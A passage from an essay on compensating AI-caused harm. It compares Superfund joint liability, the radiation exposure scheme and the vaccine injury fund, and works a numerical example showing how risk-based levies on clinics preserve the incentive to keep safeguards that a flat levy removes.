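| Vaccine injuries | A fund financed by a tax on each dose | Nothing between manufacturers, though claimants may need to link the injury to a vaccine |
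| Radiation exposure at work | The federal government | Determines whether a claim qualifies, but doesn't divide the payment |

In practice, any responsible party under Superfund may have to pay for the whole clean-up unless it proves that the harm can be divided. This is harsher than Hilbert's description, in which each contributor is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), which Hilbert cites, two railway companies proved that the harm could be divided. They owned part of the land under a polluted chemical business in California. The trial court multiplied their 19 percent of the land by the 45 percent of the time that the business had used it, and then by two-thirds, because the chemicals spilled there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The result was about 6 percent, which the court raised to 9 percent to allow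 for error. The Supreme Court upheld that figure.

The dosing injury has no equivalent of land area or years of use, so no party could use such a measure to prove that its share was smaller. But Superfund also makes owners and operators liable because of their connection to the site, without proof that each one's conduct was a but-for cause. A similar law for AI could make the clinic liable because it deployed the system, and the clinic could no longer avoid liability by blaming the nurse. A careful clinic would object that it had done nothing wrong, and the best response would be to let it recover most of the money from whoever was at fault.

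The radiation scheme uses probability as a threshold. A claim succeeds if the exposure was at least as likely as not to have caused the illness, and the scheme resolves remaining uncertainty in the worker's favour. With the invented lung cancer figures used earlier, both smoking and asbestos would pass a similar threshold. Their attributable fractions add up to more than 100 percent, but that wouldn't matter because a threshold test doesn't divide liability in proportion to them.

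The vaccine fund goes further, compensating people even when causation is unresolved. Hilbert notes that about 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury. These settlements do not establish that vaccines caused the injuries, and the figure excludes claimants who received nothing. The 1986 law behind the fund also restricts lawsuits against vaccine makers. An AI fund on the same terms would give developers valuable protection, so legislators would have to decide whether it should replace lawsuits or, as Hilbert prefers, add to them.

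The list of recognised vaccine injuries is also fairly short, which makes it practical to presume causation for some of them. AI systems can do harm in ways as different as miscalculating a dose, deleting a database and rejecting a job applicant. Such a list would be much easier to write for a fund covering medical dosing software than for one covering AI in general.

Herbosch gives a different reason for pooling. Self-driving cars may reduce accidents for everybody on the road, but their makers can't charge everyone who benefits. If the makers must pay for every remaining accident, they may build too few cars. Herbosch therefore suggests that society bear some of the loss through compulsory insurance or subsidies.

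Like insurance with a fixed premium, pooling can weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a fund for dosing injuries charges clinics a levy on each dose, and each injury costs $900,000. Half the doses go through clinics with working safeguards, which have 0.2 injuries per million doses, and the rest go through clinics without them, which have 1.8.

| Levy | Clinic with safeguards | Clinic without safeguards |
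|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | $0.90 a dose | $0.90 a dose |
| Based on risk | $0.18 a dose | $1.62 a dose |

Both levies raise enough to pay every victim in full. A clinic that gives 100,000 doses a year saves $144,000 by repairing its safeguards under the risk-based levy, but nothing under the flat levy. Yao similarly suggests lower insurance premiums for systems that ask for confirmation, show their uncertainty and keep good logs.

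Setting the levy requires estimating how much safeguards reduce injuries across many clinics, which an insurer can do from its claims. Nobody has to decide how much of one patient's injury the silent alarm caused.
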